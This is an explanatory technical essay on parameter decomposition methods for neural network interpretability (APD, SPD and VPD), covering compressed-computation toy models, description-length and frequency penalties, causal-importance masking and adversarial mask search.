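In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), including APD co-developer Stefan Heimersheim, traced the network's low loss to the residual stream. The embedding directions are only nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03, so the stream returns each input mixed with small amounts of the other 99. The MLP therefore has to correct this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. They showed that the setup is equivalent to training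 a plain MLP to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the correction.

They then varied M. A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others has a loss of 0.083 per function. (An ignored function has zero error when its input is negative, which is half the time, and an average squared error of 1/3 otherwise. Its average error is therefore 1/6, and averaging over all the functions halves that, because only half are ignored.) The original network's loss was about 0.06. With M set to zero, training never got the loss below 0.083 on sparse inputs. The loss fell steadily as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and then it rose again.

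Bhagat and colleagues tested whether M only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. They trained a network with M, then continued training on the clean task. The loss went straight back to 0.083.

The weights also reflect M. The neurons read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions in which M is positive, where the stream returns too little of the input. With 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the stream should return some mixtures of inputs at about half strength and others at up to about 1.7 times full strength. Where it returns too much, the surplus can replace part of the ReLU output, which may be why 50 neurons can concentrate on the other 50 dimensions. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that also beat 0.083, but by less than the trained weights did, so they have not fully explained the network.

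Other small networks do learn to compute more functions than they have neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 on/off inputs, which makes 4,950 functions, usually with 1,000 neurons. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups:

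| Inputs present | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is a neuron's activation with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs. Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two, and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many neurons reduces the interference from other inputs.

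Every neuron contributes to every output in this circuit, even when there are enough neurons for each pair to have its own. The circuit uses the same weights on an input for all 99 pairs that include it, so a decomposition could not give each AND a completely separate mechanism. Newgas did not run APD on this network, but suggests that APD's test tasks may have been too simple for interesting circuits to form.

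One of APD's developers agreed that compressed computation was a worse test than the team had hoped, and suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed this suggestion in 2026 and trained 50 neurons to compute 100 functions in superposition. The functions were the same ReLUs, but this network had no residual connection. With squared error, it learned only half of the functions. All five higher exponents they tried worked, and they studied the fourth power most closely.

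In the new network, each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. To confirm that the sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons in another input's set. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in an input's set, one for all other neurons and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for computing half the functions and ignoring the others.

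These findings don't affect APD's results on the toy model of superposition, but they weaken its results on compressed computation. The half-ablation test still shows that most components mattered mainly for their own inputs, but the network probably contained no computations in superposition, so the test isn't evidence that APD can separate them. The two-layer model has the same kind of embedding, so the same doubt applies to it.

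The task may also have been easier to decompose than it looked. In a later discussion of the same toy network, a commenter pointed out that for 100 independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, there are reading directions that each respond to exactly one input. One can therefore split the MLP's input matrix by input, regardless of what the neurons compute. The network from 2026 would be a better test because its sets of neurons are known, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left that test for later work.

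### Cost, settings and shrinkage

APD needs too much memory and compute for language models. Each component can be as large as the network, so for a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, this total is roughly the square of the number of weights. Computing attributions also takes one backward pass for each output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

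The results also depend heavily on settings, especially on k and on how much weight each criterion gets. The best k was not simply the average number of features present:

| Toy model | Features present per input, on average | k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 |
| Compressed computation | 1 | 1.28 |

Sharkey told AXRP that the team searched for values of k that produced the mechanisms they already knew about. Nobody could do this for a network whose mechanisms are unknown, so the toy results show that a good value exists, but not that researchers would recognise it. The larger toy models were somewhat less sensitive to k, and Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the sensitivity comes from strong interference in very small spaces.

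They offer two explanations for the components being too short. In the toy model of superposition, components may be learning small parts of one another to reproduce the network's interference, as component 2 had to do when features 1 and 3 coincided. In compressed computation, much of the shrinkage comes from k being too large on some batches, which spreads a function over several components. Because a k fixed in advance can be too large or too small, a better method would have to determine how many components each input needs.

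Storage is easier to reduce because a rank-one piece can be stored as two vectors. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, these take 3,840 numbers in total, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix.

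## Measuring the complexity of a decomposition

APD is designed to use few components on each input and to keep each component simple. These goals conflict because splitting a component makes the pieces simpler but can increase the number needed for an input. Weighing the goals against each other requires a common unit, and Braun and colleagues chose the bit.

### Description length

Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) puts it, the best model is the one that most compresses the data. In its two-part form, the length of a description is

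L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has the model.

Suppose a coin lands heads on 900 of 1,000 flips. Listing the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating that the coin lands heads 90% of the time takes about 10 bits, if the percentage has three decimal digits. A code that uses fewer bits for heads than for tails can then list the flips in about 469 bits, for a total of 479. For ten flips with nine heads, this method takes about 15 bits, while the plain list takes 10. A model is therefore worth stating only if it shortens the list of results by more bits than it takes to state the model.

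### The cost of one input

In APD, a description of what the network does on each input states which components it uses and how strongly. If there are C components and each strength takes α bits to state, a complete list of strengths takes Cα bits. When most strengths are zero, it is shorter to list only the active components, using log₂ C bits for each one's index and α bits for its strength. With 1,000 components and α = 8, the complete list takes 8,000 bits, while a list of 20 active components takes about 360. Listing only the active components takes fewer bits as long as fewer than about 445 are active.

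This assumes that every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues treat a component of higher rank as several rank-one pieces that share an index. Two pieces that the network always uses together cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α as one. The cost of an input x is therefore

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)), summed over the components in use

where the rank of a component is the total over all of the network's weight matrices. The first term is the price of naming the components and corresponds to minimality. The second is the price of their contents and corresponds to simplicity.

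The value of α determines how finely the method divides the network. If α is zero, rank adds nothing to the complexity, and the simplest decomposition is a single component containing the whole network, which needs no index. As α grows, the indices that name components contribute relatively less to the complexity, and in the limit every component has rank one. The principle doesn't fix α, so the number of mechanisms depends partly on the value chosen.

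The formula also leaves out L(M), the number of bits needed to describe the components once. With enough data, this description length becomes negligible per input, but only if the list of components stops growing. A decomposition with a separate rank-one component for each of a million training inputs would be a lookup table, yet it would need just 20 + α bits per input, since log₂ of a million is about 20. Only the other requirements rule it out, mainly the requirement that removing any combination of unused components must leave the output unchanged.

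### Five features again

The matrix that stores five features in two dimensions shows how the best decomposition depends on the data. Kept whole, it has rank two and needs no index, so it costs 2α bits whenever any feature is present. Split by column, it has five rank-one components, and each feature present costs α + log₂ 5, or α + 2.32. With α = 8, the costs in bits are:

| Features present | Whole matrix | Split by column |
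|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 31.0 |

(This ignores the occasional input on which interference brings in the column of an absent feature.)

Splitting the matrix into columns gives a shorter description when one feature is present and a longer one when two or more are. Since the network has only one decomposition for all inputs, we compare the average description lengths. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average is 2.6 bits per input for the columns and 3.6 for the whole matrix. At 30%, it is 15.5 bits for the columns and 13.3 for the whole matrix. The two are equal at about 22%, when slightly more than one feature is present on average.

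The weights could be identical in all these cases. Someone who decomposed the same matrix using inputs with many features present would conclude that it has a single two-dimensional mechanism. The result also depends on α. When α is below 2.32, keeping the matrix whole gives a lower complexity even if each input has only one feature.

### From rank to singular values

Gradient descent cannot minimise this complexity measure directly, because it depends on the number of components in use and their ranks. These are whole numbers that stay constant under most small changes to the weights and then jump, so they provide no useful gradient.

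APD uses a fixed budget of k components per input instead of the number of components. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the attributions, each raised to a power of at most 1, but this worked less well, and they did not identify why.

For rank, APD uses singular values, the strengths of the perpendicular rank-one pieces into which SVD splits a matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. APD replaces this count with a sum of powers:

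rank(P) → Σ |λₘ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

Here λₘ are the singular values of all the component's matrices. The sum is the matrix's Schatten p-norm raised to the power p. As p approaches zero, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank.

With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2. A matrix with singular values 1.41 and 0 has the same total of squared entries but a penalty of only 1.19, so training favours concentrating a component's strength in fewer pieces. With p = 2, the two penalties would be equal, so this pressure would disappear. A small p also tends to make training remove pieces that contribute little, because the penalty's slope is larger at small singular values. At p = ½, the slope is ten times as large at a singular value of 0.01 as at 1.

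Running SVD on every component after every training step would be slow. APD avoids this by storing each component as a sum of rank-one pieces from the start. It uses the length of a piece's reading vector multiplied by the length of its writing vector in place of a singular value, and the penalty then pushes these vectors towards the true singular directions. The complete objective is

loss = faithfulness + β · minimality + α · simplicity

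where faithfulness and minimality are the errors in the weights and in the output that APD's training loop already measures, and simplicity is the sum of powers for the components in use.

Because of this substitution, training can reduce the loss by making components weaker as well as by making them simpler. Multiplying a matrix by 0.9 leaves its rank unchanged but lowers the penalty by about 5% at p = ½. Braun and colleagues suspect that a compromise between this penalty and accurate outputs helped make the components in their toy models too short.

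### Where rank fails

The next method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), dropped the simplicity penalty. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent already had the lowest possible rank and belonged to a single matrix, so they reasoned that training only needed to limit how many were in use. SPD does this by penalising causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that predicts whether a subcomponent can be ablated on a given input without changing the output.

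But a rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated circuits, as with the cat and car mechanisms that write to the same direction. For example, if one circuit reads (1, 0), another reads (0, 1), and both write (1, 2), their sum is a rank-one matrix that reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 2). The sum is also rank-one when two circuits read the same direction and write to different ones.

Braun and colleagues saw signs of this problem while developing adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 successor to SPD. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the subcomponent's reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

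Braun and colleagues also give a cleaner theoretical example, based on the construction that Gibson described in *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), which passes a signal back and forth between two blocks of neurons. The version they consider has 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, with exactly one circuit active on each input. Ignoring the neurons that carry labels, one can picture eight neurons in one layer connected to eight in the next by 64 weights, one for each circuit. The circuit from neuron 3 to neuron 7 uses only the weight between those two neurons, because a large negative bias switches off the other seven neurons in the second layer.

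The eight weights that leave neuron 3 form a rank-one matrix because they all multiply the same neuron's activation. The layer can therefore be described with 64 components or with eight. Each input uses exactly one rank-one component in either description, so the importance penalty is the same. The eight-component description is wrong because each merged component contains eight weights, only one of which matters on any given input. But it takes fewer bits, since identifying one of eight components takes 3 bits and identifying one of 64 takes 6.

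### A penalty on frequency

VPD adds a penalty on how often the network uses each subcomponent. If s is the sum of a subcomponent's causal importances over a batch of text, with each raised to a power p, the subcomponent adds

s · log₂(1 + s)

to the penalty, which VPD then divides by the number of token positions in the batch. If every importance is exactly 0 or 1, s is the number of positions where the network uses the subcomponent. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slightly faster than the number of uses, so one subcomponent that handles two jobs costs more than two that handle one each. For two circuits that the network uses 100 times each and never together, the penalties before the division are:

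| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two subcomponents, 100 uses each | 200 | 1,332 |
| One merged subcomponent, 200 uses | 200 | 1,530 |

The importance penalty is the same for these decompositions, but the frequency penalty is lower for the separate subcomponents by almost exactly one unit per use. For a group of eight circuits in the ping-pong example, the difference is almost three units per use. If the network uses each circuit 100 times, the frequency penalty is about 7,720 for the merged subcomponent and about 5,330 for the eight separate ones.

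Splitting a mechanism does not by itself lower the penalty. If the network uses a mechanism 200 times and needs both halves each time, splitting it in two doubles the penalty from 1,530 to 3,060.

Braun and colleagues weighted the frequency penalty half as heavily as the importance penalty when decomposing their language model. With this weighting, the total penalty is 866 for the separate subcomponents in the table and 965 for the merged one. If the network used both circuits at once on more than 18 of their 100 uses, merging them would give a lower total, provided the result still had rank one.

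The logarithm can be justified by description length. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error every time the network uses it. If the total error over a batch has to stay below a fixed limit, a subcomponent used twice as often can have only half as much error per use, so its numbers need slightly more bits. These additional bits grow with the logarithm of the number of uses, s. Adding them up over every use gives a total of roughly s log₂ s bits. The argument assumes that the same small error does about equal harm in every subcomponent.

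Braun and colleagues say they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. They found that it worked well enough, and that giving the penalty too little weight tended to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings. The penalty is probably also weak for very rare circuits, because it counts uses within one batch. Each batch in the language-model run had 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions, so two circuits that each occur once in a million positions would seldom appear in the same batch. A single use adds one unit to the penalty whether or not the circuits share a subcomponent.

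### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, such as the two rank-one pieces of a rotation, or pieces in different matrices. With SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues did the grouping informally, because they knew the mechanisms of their toy models. For VPD, Braun and colleagues wrote a clustering procedure that returns to description length. The cost of a grouping is

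Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α · rᵢ), summed over the k groups

where sᵢ is the number of positions where the network uses at least one member of group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group.

The two terms correspond to two uses of a decomposition. To explain a whole dataset, it makes sense to send the full list of components once and then only their indices, at log₂ k bits each. To explain a single input to someone without that list, the message has to contain the matrices themselves, so its length is proportional to their rank. The value of α sets how much the second use matters relative to the first. Short lists of indices make it easier to combine explanations of many inputs, and small matrices make each explanation easier to follow.

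For example, suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that an index takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Two subcomponents with 100 uses each cost 200 × 18 = 3,600 bits if they stay separate. If 90 of those uses coincide, the merged group is in use at 110 positions and costs 110 × 26 = 2,860, so merging is better. If only 50 coincide, it costs 150 × 26 = 3,900, and the two should stay apart. In general, merging two equally frequent subcomponents shortens the description if

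α < (q / (1 − q)) · log₂(k) / 2

where q is the chance that the network uses one of them when it uses the other. With 1,024 groups, an α of 1 merges pairs that coincide more than 17% of the time, an α of 8 requires 62%, and an α of 45 requires 90%.

If we counted the second reader's bits literally, the total would be enormous. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify, or about 123,000 bits at ordinary 32-bit precision. With 10,000 groups, subcomponents would have to be active together more than 99.99% of the time before merging them saved any bits. In practice, researchers adjust α to get groups of a useful size.

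The procedure works as follows:

1. Put each subcomponent in a group of its own, and count it as in use wherever its causal importance is above 0.01.
2. Calculate how much each possible merger of two groups would change the total cost.
3. Choose a merger at random, with a strong preference for the cheapest. The best one has about an 18% chance, and the five best together have about 63%. The randomness helps the procedure avoid early choices that look good but lead to a poor result.
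4. Repeat until only one group remains, then go back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

The procedure's complexity estimates are approximate because it adds up the ranks of a group's members, although the group's true rank can be lower. It would count the whole pentagon matrix as rank five instead of two, and at α = 8 it would choose separate columns even on inputs with three features present. It also compares the members' uses only at the same token position. An attention circuit that attends to an earlier copy of the current token uses its query part at the current position and its key part at the earlier one, so the procedure may never group them.

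Another drawback of grouping after training is that the training condition is stricter than necessary. It requires the output to stay the same when any unused subcomponent is removed by itself, even if the rest of its component stays, but components only need to be removable as a whole. Braun and colleagues do not know whether this causes problems in practice. They also did not tune α carefully. They rarely used the groups because most of the subcomponents in their language model were interpretable by themselves, so the clustering has had little testing.

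### Dependence on layers

Rank depends on how a network is divided into matrices, even when the computation is the same. Suppose one neuron in an MLP reads one direction from the residual stream and writes to another. Its mechanism has a rank-one piece in each of the up and down matrices, so its total rank is two. Another network could have a similar neuron in each of two MLPs, both reading the same direction and each writing half as much. Together, the two neurons would add the same vector to the stream as the single neuron does, but their mechanism would have a total rank of four.

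APD is therefore biased against mechanisms that span several layers. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be one reason APD put some output weights in the wrong components when they tested it on a network they had written by hand. SPD and VPD share the bias because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans more matrices needs more subcomponents.

Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that does not refer to layers, and tentatively suggest a version of the local learning coefficient. Many settings of the weights can perform almost as well as the trained ones, and the coefficient measures how quickly this set shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights make little difference, so the weights can be specified less precisely.

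There is good evidence that the learning coefficient, λ, is related to description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, under certain technical conditions, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n for n data points. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

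These results concern whole models, whereas a decomposition requires measuring the complexity of each component. The coefficient is also hard to check, since nobody knows its true value for large transformers. Urdshals and colleagues regard their compression results partly as a test of the estimates. The suggestion remains speculative, and VPD still relies on rank-one pieces and the frequency penalty.

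### Describing weights or describing computation

A more basic objection, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge, is that interpretability researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning how each step transforms its input, including the nonlinearities. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find short descriptions of activations instead, and VPD to find short descriptions of the weights in use.

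Two sets of weights can be equally simple and still perform computations of different complexity. Suppose a layer with two ReLU neurons receives two numbers, x and y, and has one rank-one piece for each number. In one version, the piece for x writes to the first neuron with strength 1.41, and the piece for y writes to the second with the same strength. Each neuron depends on only one number, so each piece can be understood separately. In the other version, the piece for x writes (1, 1) and the piece for y writes (1, −1), so the neurons compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x − y), and the effect of removing one piece depends on the other. When x is 1, removing the piece for x changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0) if y is 0, but from (3, 0) to (2, 0) if y is 2.

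The pieces have the same rank and strength in both versions. If the network also uses them equally often, the importance and frequency penalties are equal too, but an explanation of the second version has to include the interaction. Braun and colleagues regard their penalties as stand-ins that may fail in ways they have not yet found. Finding a general measure of how simple a component's computation is remains an open problem.

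## Deciding which components an input uses

All the complexity measures above count the components used on an input, so they depend on what "used" means. Under the basic test, a component is unused if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to pulling blocks out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. Nobody can try every combination of removals on every input, and APD, SPD and VPD differ mainly in how they avoid having to.

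### Where gradients mislead

APD uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each component, then keeps the components with the largest estimates, an average of k per input. These estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a component is usually a large change. They are least accurate when a unit is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input hardly affect its output.

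Gradient estimates most understate a component's importance when it firmly determines where an attention head attends. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. Softmax gives the first position a 0.99995 share of attention. The slope there is only 0.000045, so the gradient estimate is that removing the component would lower the share by 0.00045. Removing it actually makes both scores 0 and lowers the share to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times as large. If the component had supplied a score of 1 instead, the estimate would have been 0.20 and the true change 0.23.

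ReLU neurons cause a similar problem. If one component adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 5, the neuron receives −2 and outputs 0. The slope there is zero, so both components get an attribution of zero through this neuron. But removing the second component raises the output to 3.

These errors also affect what the components learn, because APD trains the components it selects to reproduce the output. Components wrongly left out receive no gradient from that loss, which makes the mistake hard for training to correct. A tiny change can also move a component in or out of the top k, and such jumps tend to make training unstable.

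### Predicting what can be removed

SPD replaces the estimate with a prediction, which it tests by removing parts of the weights. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ, where v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and u_c is the direction it writes. For each input x, SPD predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, one can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output. If it is 0.95, one can remove up to 5%, and if it is 1, none.

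To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c

Here r_c, called the source, is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the mask lies somewhere between g_c(x) and 1. For example, an importance of 0.2 and a source of 0.5 give a mask of 0.6. The masked matrix is W′(r) = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where r stands for all the sources together. Training then reduces two losses:

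reconstruction loss = D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) )

importance loss = Σ g_c(x)ᵖ, summed over all subcomponents of all matrices

In these formulas, f(x | W) is the network's output on x with weights W, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and p is a positive number. D is squared error in the toy models and KL divergence in language models. Another loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

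If every importance were 1, SPD would never remove anything and the reconstruction loss would be zero. The importance loss pushes all the importances down, so a component's importance stays high only where randomly removing it damages the output. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the reconstruction loss once with all the matrices masked and once with each matrix masked alone, because masking them all together gives a noisy signal.

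Each subcomponent has a small auxiliary network that computes its importance. The network has one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and its only input is the dot product of v_c with the activations that enter the matrix. This design takes little compute, but it gives the network no information about later layers. A subcomponent might therefore get an unnecessarily high importance when a later layer always cancels its effect.

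Researchers don't have to choose k. They still have to set the weight of the importance loss, but it doesn't need to be as exact as k, whose right value depends on how many mechanisms an input needs. In an ideal case, without interference or rounding errors, any positive weight would work. Unused subcomponents also keep receiving gradients, since their masks are almost never exactly zero. And because the importance loss penalises the importances and not the sizes of the matrices, it doesn't push the subcomponents to become too small.

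### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated APD's experiments and added harder ones. The table compares the columns of the storage matrix in the toy model of superposition with the best-matching pieces each method found. APD did not find the right pieces when the researchers put an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the network.

| Toy model | Cosine similarity, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
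|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) almost eliminates the shrinkage. In the smallest model, it started with 20 subcomponents and reduced 15 of them to near zero, leaving one for each of the five features.

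The identity matrix tests the earlier argument that pieces that must sum to a matrix cannot keep splitting the way a transcoder's latents can. In the smaller network, SPD again found five subcomponents for the five features. It also found exactly two for the two-dimensional identity matrix, although it had 20 available for that matrix too. This is the first experimental support for what had been a thought experiment, though it comes from a very small case.

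On the compressed-computation network, which has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, APD and SPD give different results for the MLP's output matrix. Both methods split the input matrix into one piece per input. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, one per input, while SPD split it into 50 rank-one pieces. Nearly all 50 are in use whatever the input is, so they amount to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a badly chosen k. But they had originally considered both answers possible, so the experiment doesn't show SPD recovering a known mechanism. SPD also started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, the number expected for the input matrix.

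The results still depended on the weight of the importance loss. When it was too low, one input used many subcomponents of the input matrix. When it was too high, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per input, much as had happened with APD, and the importances fell far below 1. In their 2026 paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to SPD allowing masks to go slightly below zero, which it did to keep gradients flowing. The splitting largely disappeared when they prevented this.

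SPD also handled networks whose neurons are spread over two or three MLPs, whereas APD struggled with more than two. In the three-layer network, which has 102 inputs and 17 neurons per MLP, SPD found a group of subcomponents for each input and one rank-51 component that covers all three output matrices. But the results for both the two-layer and three-layer networks depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand why.

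SPD needs far fewer parameters than APD, even on a network this small. The MLP in the compressed-computation network has 100,000 weights, so 130 full-size APD components have 13 million parameters. SPD's 200 subcomponents have 210,000, and the networks that predict their importances add about 10,000. SPD also avoids APD's separate backward pass for each of the 100 outputs.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew roughly what to look for. For other networks, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest indirect checks, such as inserting an identity matrix into a language model and adjusting the settings until SPD recovers it as a single component. This is better than no check, but settings that recover an inserted matrix may not suit the mechanisms the model learned in training.

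### Components that cancel, and components that back each other up

SPD and VPD keep Braun and colleagues' rule for APD that the output must stay the same whichever combination of unused components one removes, wholly or partly. A looser rule would only check the output after removing all the unused components together. That check could count components as unused when their effects cancel, even though removing just one of them would change the output.

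Suppose on some input, component A adds 5 to the score of a token and component B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so under the looser rule both could count as unused. Removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5, so under the stricter rule both must count as used. This seems right, since the network performs both steps, and an explanation without them would not show that the score depends on the balance between them.

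The opposite case is harder, where one component backs up another, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. Suppose components A and B each supply 1 to a unit that outputs their sum, capped at 1. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 satisfies the stricter rule, because every permitted mask leaves the output at 1. The reverse also satisfies it, as does giving each an importance of 0.5, because two masks of at least 0.5 add up to at least 1.

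The rule allows all three assignments, so the importance loss determines which one training favours. Sharing gives a loss of 0.5 at p = 2 and about 1.5 at p = 0.4, while choosing one component gives a loss of 1 at both values. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because larger values are easier to optimise and smaller ones come closer to counting the components in use. By the end, the loss favours choosing one component, but nothing in the network determines whether it should be A or B.

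Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that in networks that repair themselves after damage, a subcomponent can be causally important even if removing it would leave the output intact. A causal importance of 1 therefore means that the subcomponent belongs to one sufficient set, and there may be others.

### A lookup table that reproduces every output

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why they insist on every combination by giving a more extreme version of the earlier example with specialist networks and a filler component. In this version, a lookup table has one made-up component for each training input. Each of these components has importance 1 on its own input and 0 on all others, and the filler has importance 0 on every input.

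Each input uses only one component, which reproduces the output perfectly. But the components were constructed without any need to look inside the network, so they explain nothing about how it works and would be useless on new inputs.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter rule excludes this. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three components of weight 2 and a last component of weight 2 − 6 = −4. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 2. The other three are supposed to be unused, so removing only the last one should make no difference, but it raises both the total weight and the output to 6. A decomposition with one component of weight 2, used on every input, satisfies the rule.

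Combining explanations fails in the same example. The lookup table explains input 1 with the first component and input 2 with the second. Adding the two components to explain both inputs gives a total weight of 4, which produces the wrong output on each.

With a mechanistically faithful decomposition, this can't happen. Let S₁ be the set of components that the input x₁ uses and S₂ the set that x₂ uses, and write f(x | S) for the output when only the components in S are present. Everything in S₂ that is not in S₁ is unused on x₁, so keeping it has no effect there, and the same holds the other way round:

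f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

Researchers could then combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and combine those to cover more and more of the model. The rule also matters for editing, because if someone removes the subcomponents used in texts about biology, the model should behave as before on every input that does not use them.

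### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks catch simple violations. If A and B from the cancelling pair both had an importance of 0, the score would be off by about 1.7 on average, and training would soon raise their importances. But random masks can miss the same problem when it is spread over many subcomponents.

Suppose 500 subcomponents each add 0.01 to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Random masks typically change the score by only 0.09, because the individual changes mostly cancel. Removing just the 500 negative subcomponents changes it by 5, but a random draw would practically never come close to this combination. With so many subcomponents, random masks always leave about half of the unused weights in place, so they hardly test what happens when nearly all of these weights are gone.

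This turned out to matter in language models. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random masks only, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds a second reconstruction loss, which has the same formula but uses sources chosen to do the most damage:

adversarial loss = max over r of D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) ), averaged over the batch

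The method approximates the maximum loss by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the sources in the direction that raises the loss and resetting any that leave the range from 0 to 1. The search can change each subcomponent only as much as its importance allows, so it cannot change a subcomponent with an importance of 1. In a comparison of two otherwise identical runs, the adversarial loss helped most when the sources were small, meaning that most of each unused subcomponent was missing.

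A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute. Instead, VPD keeps one set of sources throughout training and improves it three times per step, for a total of 1.2 million updates over the 400,000 steps of the language-model run. Each place in the batch has its own sources but receives a new text at every step, so the sources cannot adapt to any one text. VPD still uses random masks, with equal weight, mainly to keep training from stalling early on. It also masks a random selection of the matrices each time, instead of running a separate pass for every matrix as SPD does.

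The subcomponents need not add up exactly to the original weights during training, so VPD adds a remainder to each matrix to make up the difference. The remainder can have any rank and could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore fixes its importance at 0, lets the search remove it like any other unused part, and keeps it small with a separate penalty. The last loss is the frequency penalty.

VPD also replaces SPD's many small importance networks with a single transformer, which receives the activations from all 24 decomposed matrices at every token position, including later ones. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder this powerful would be suspected of finding features that the language model couldn't read. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this less of a problem for causal importance,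 because the transformer only predicts which components can be removed, and masking then tests the prediction.

That defence depends on which masks training uses. If training checked only the output with the importances themselves as masks, the importance network could select any combination of subcomponents that happened to give the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues report that almost perfect scores on this measure are trivial to achieve. Random and adversarial sources prevent such selection because the importance network controls only the lower limit of each mask.

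### How robust the 2026 decomposition is

Because the sources used in training could get stuck at a poor maximum, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition with new sources. They used a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each and applied the same sources to every text. The table gives the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence |
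|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
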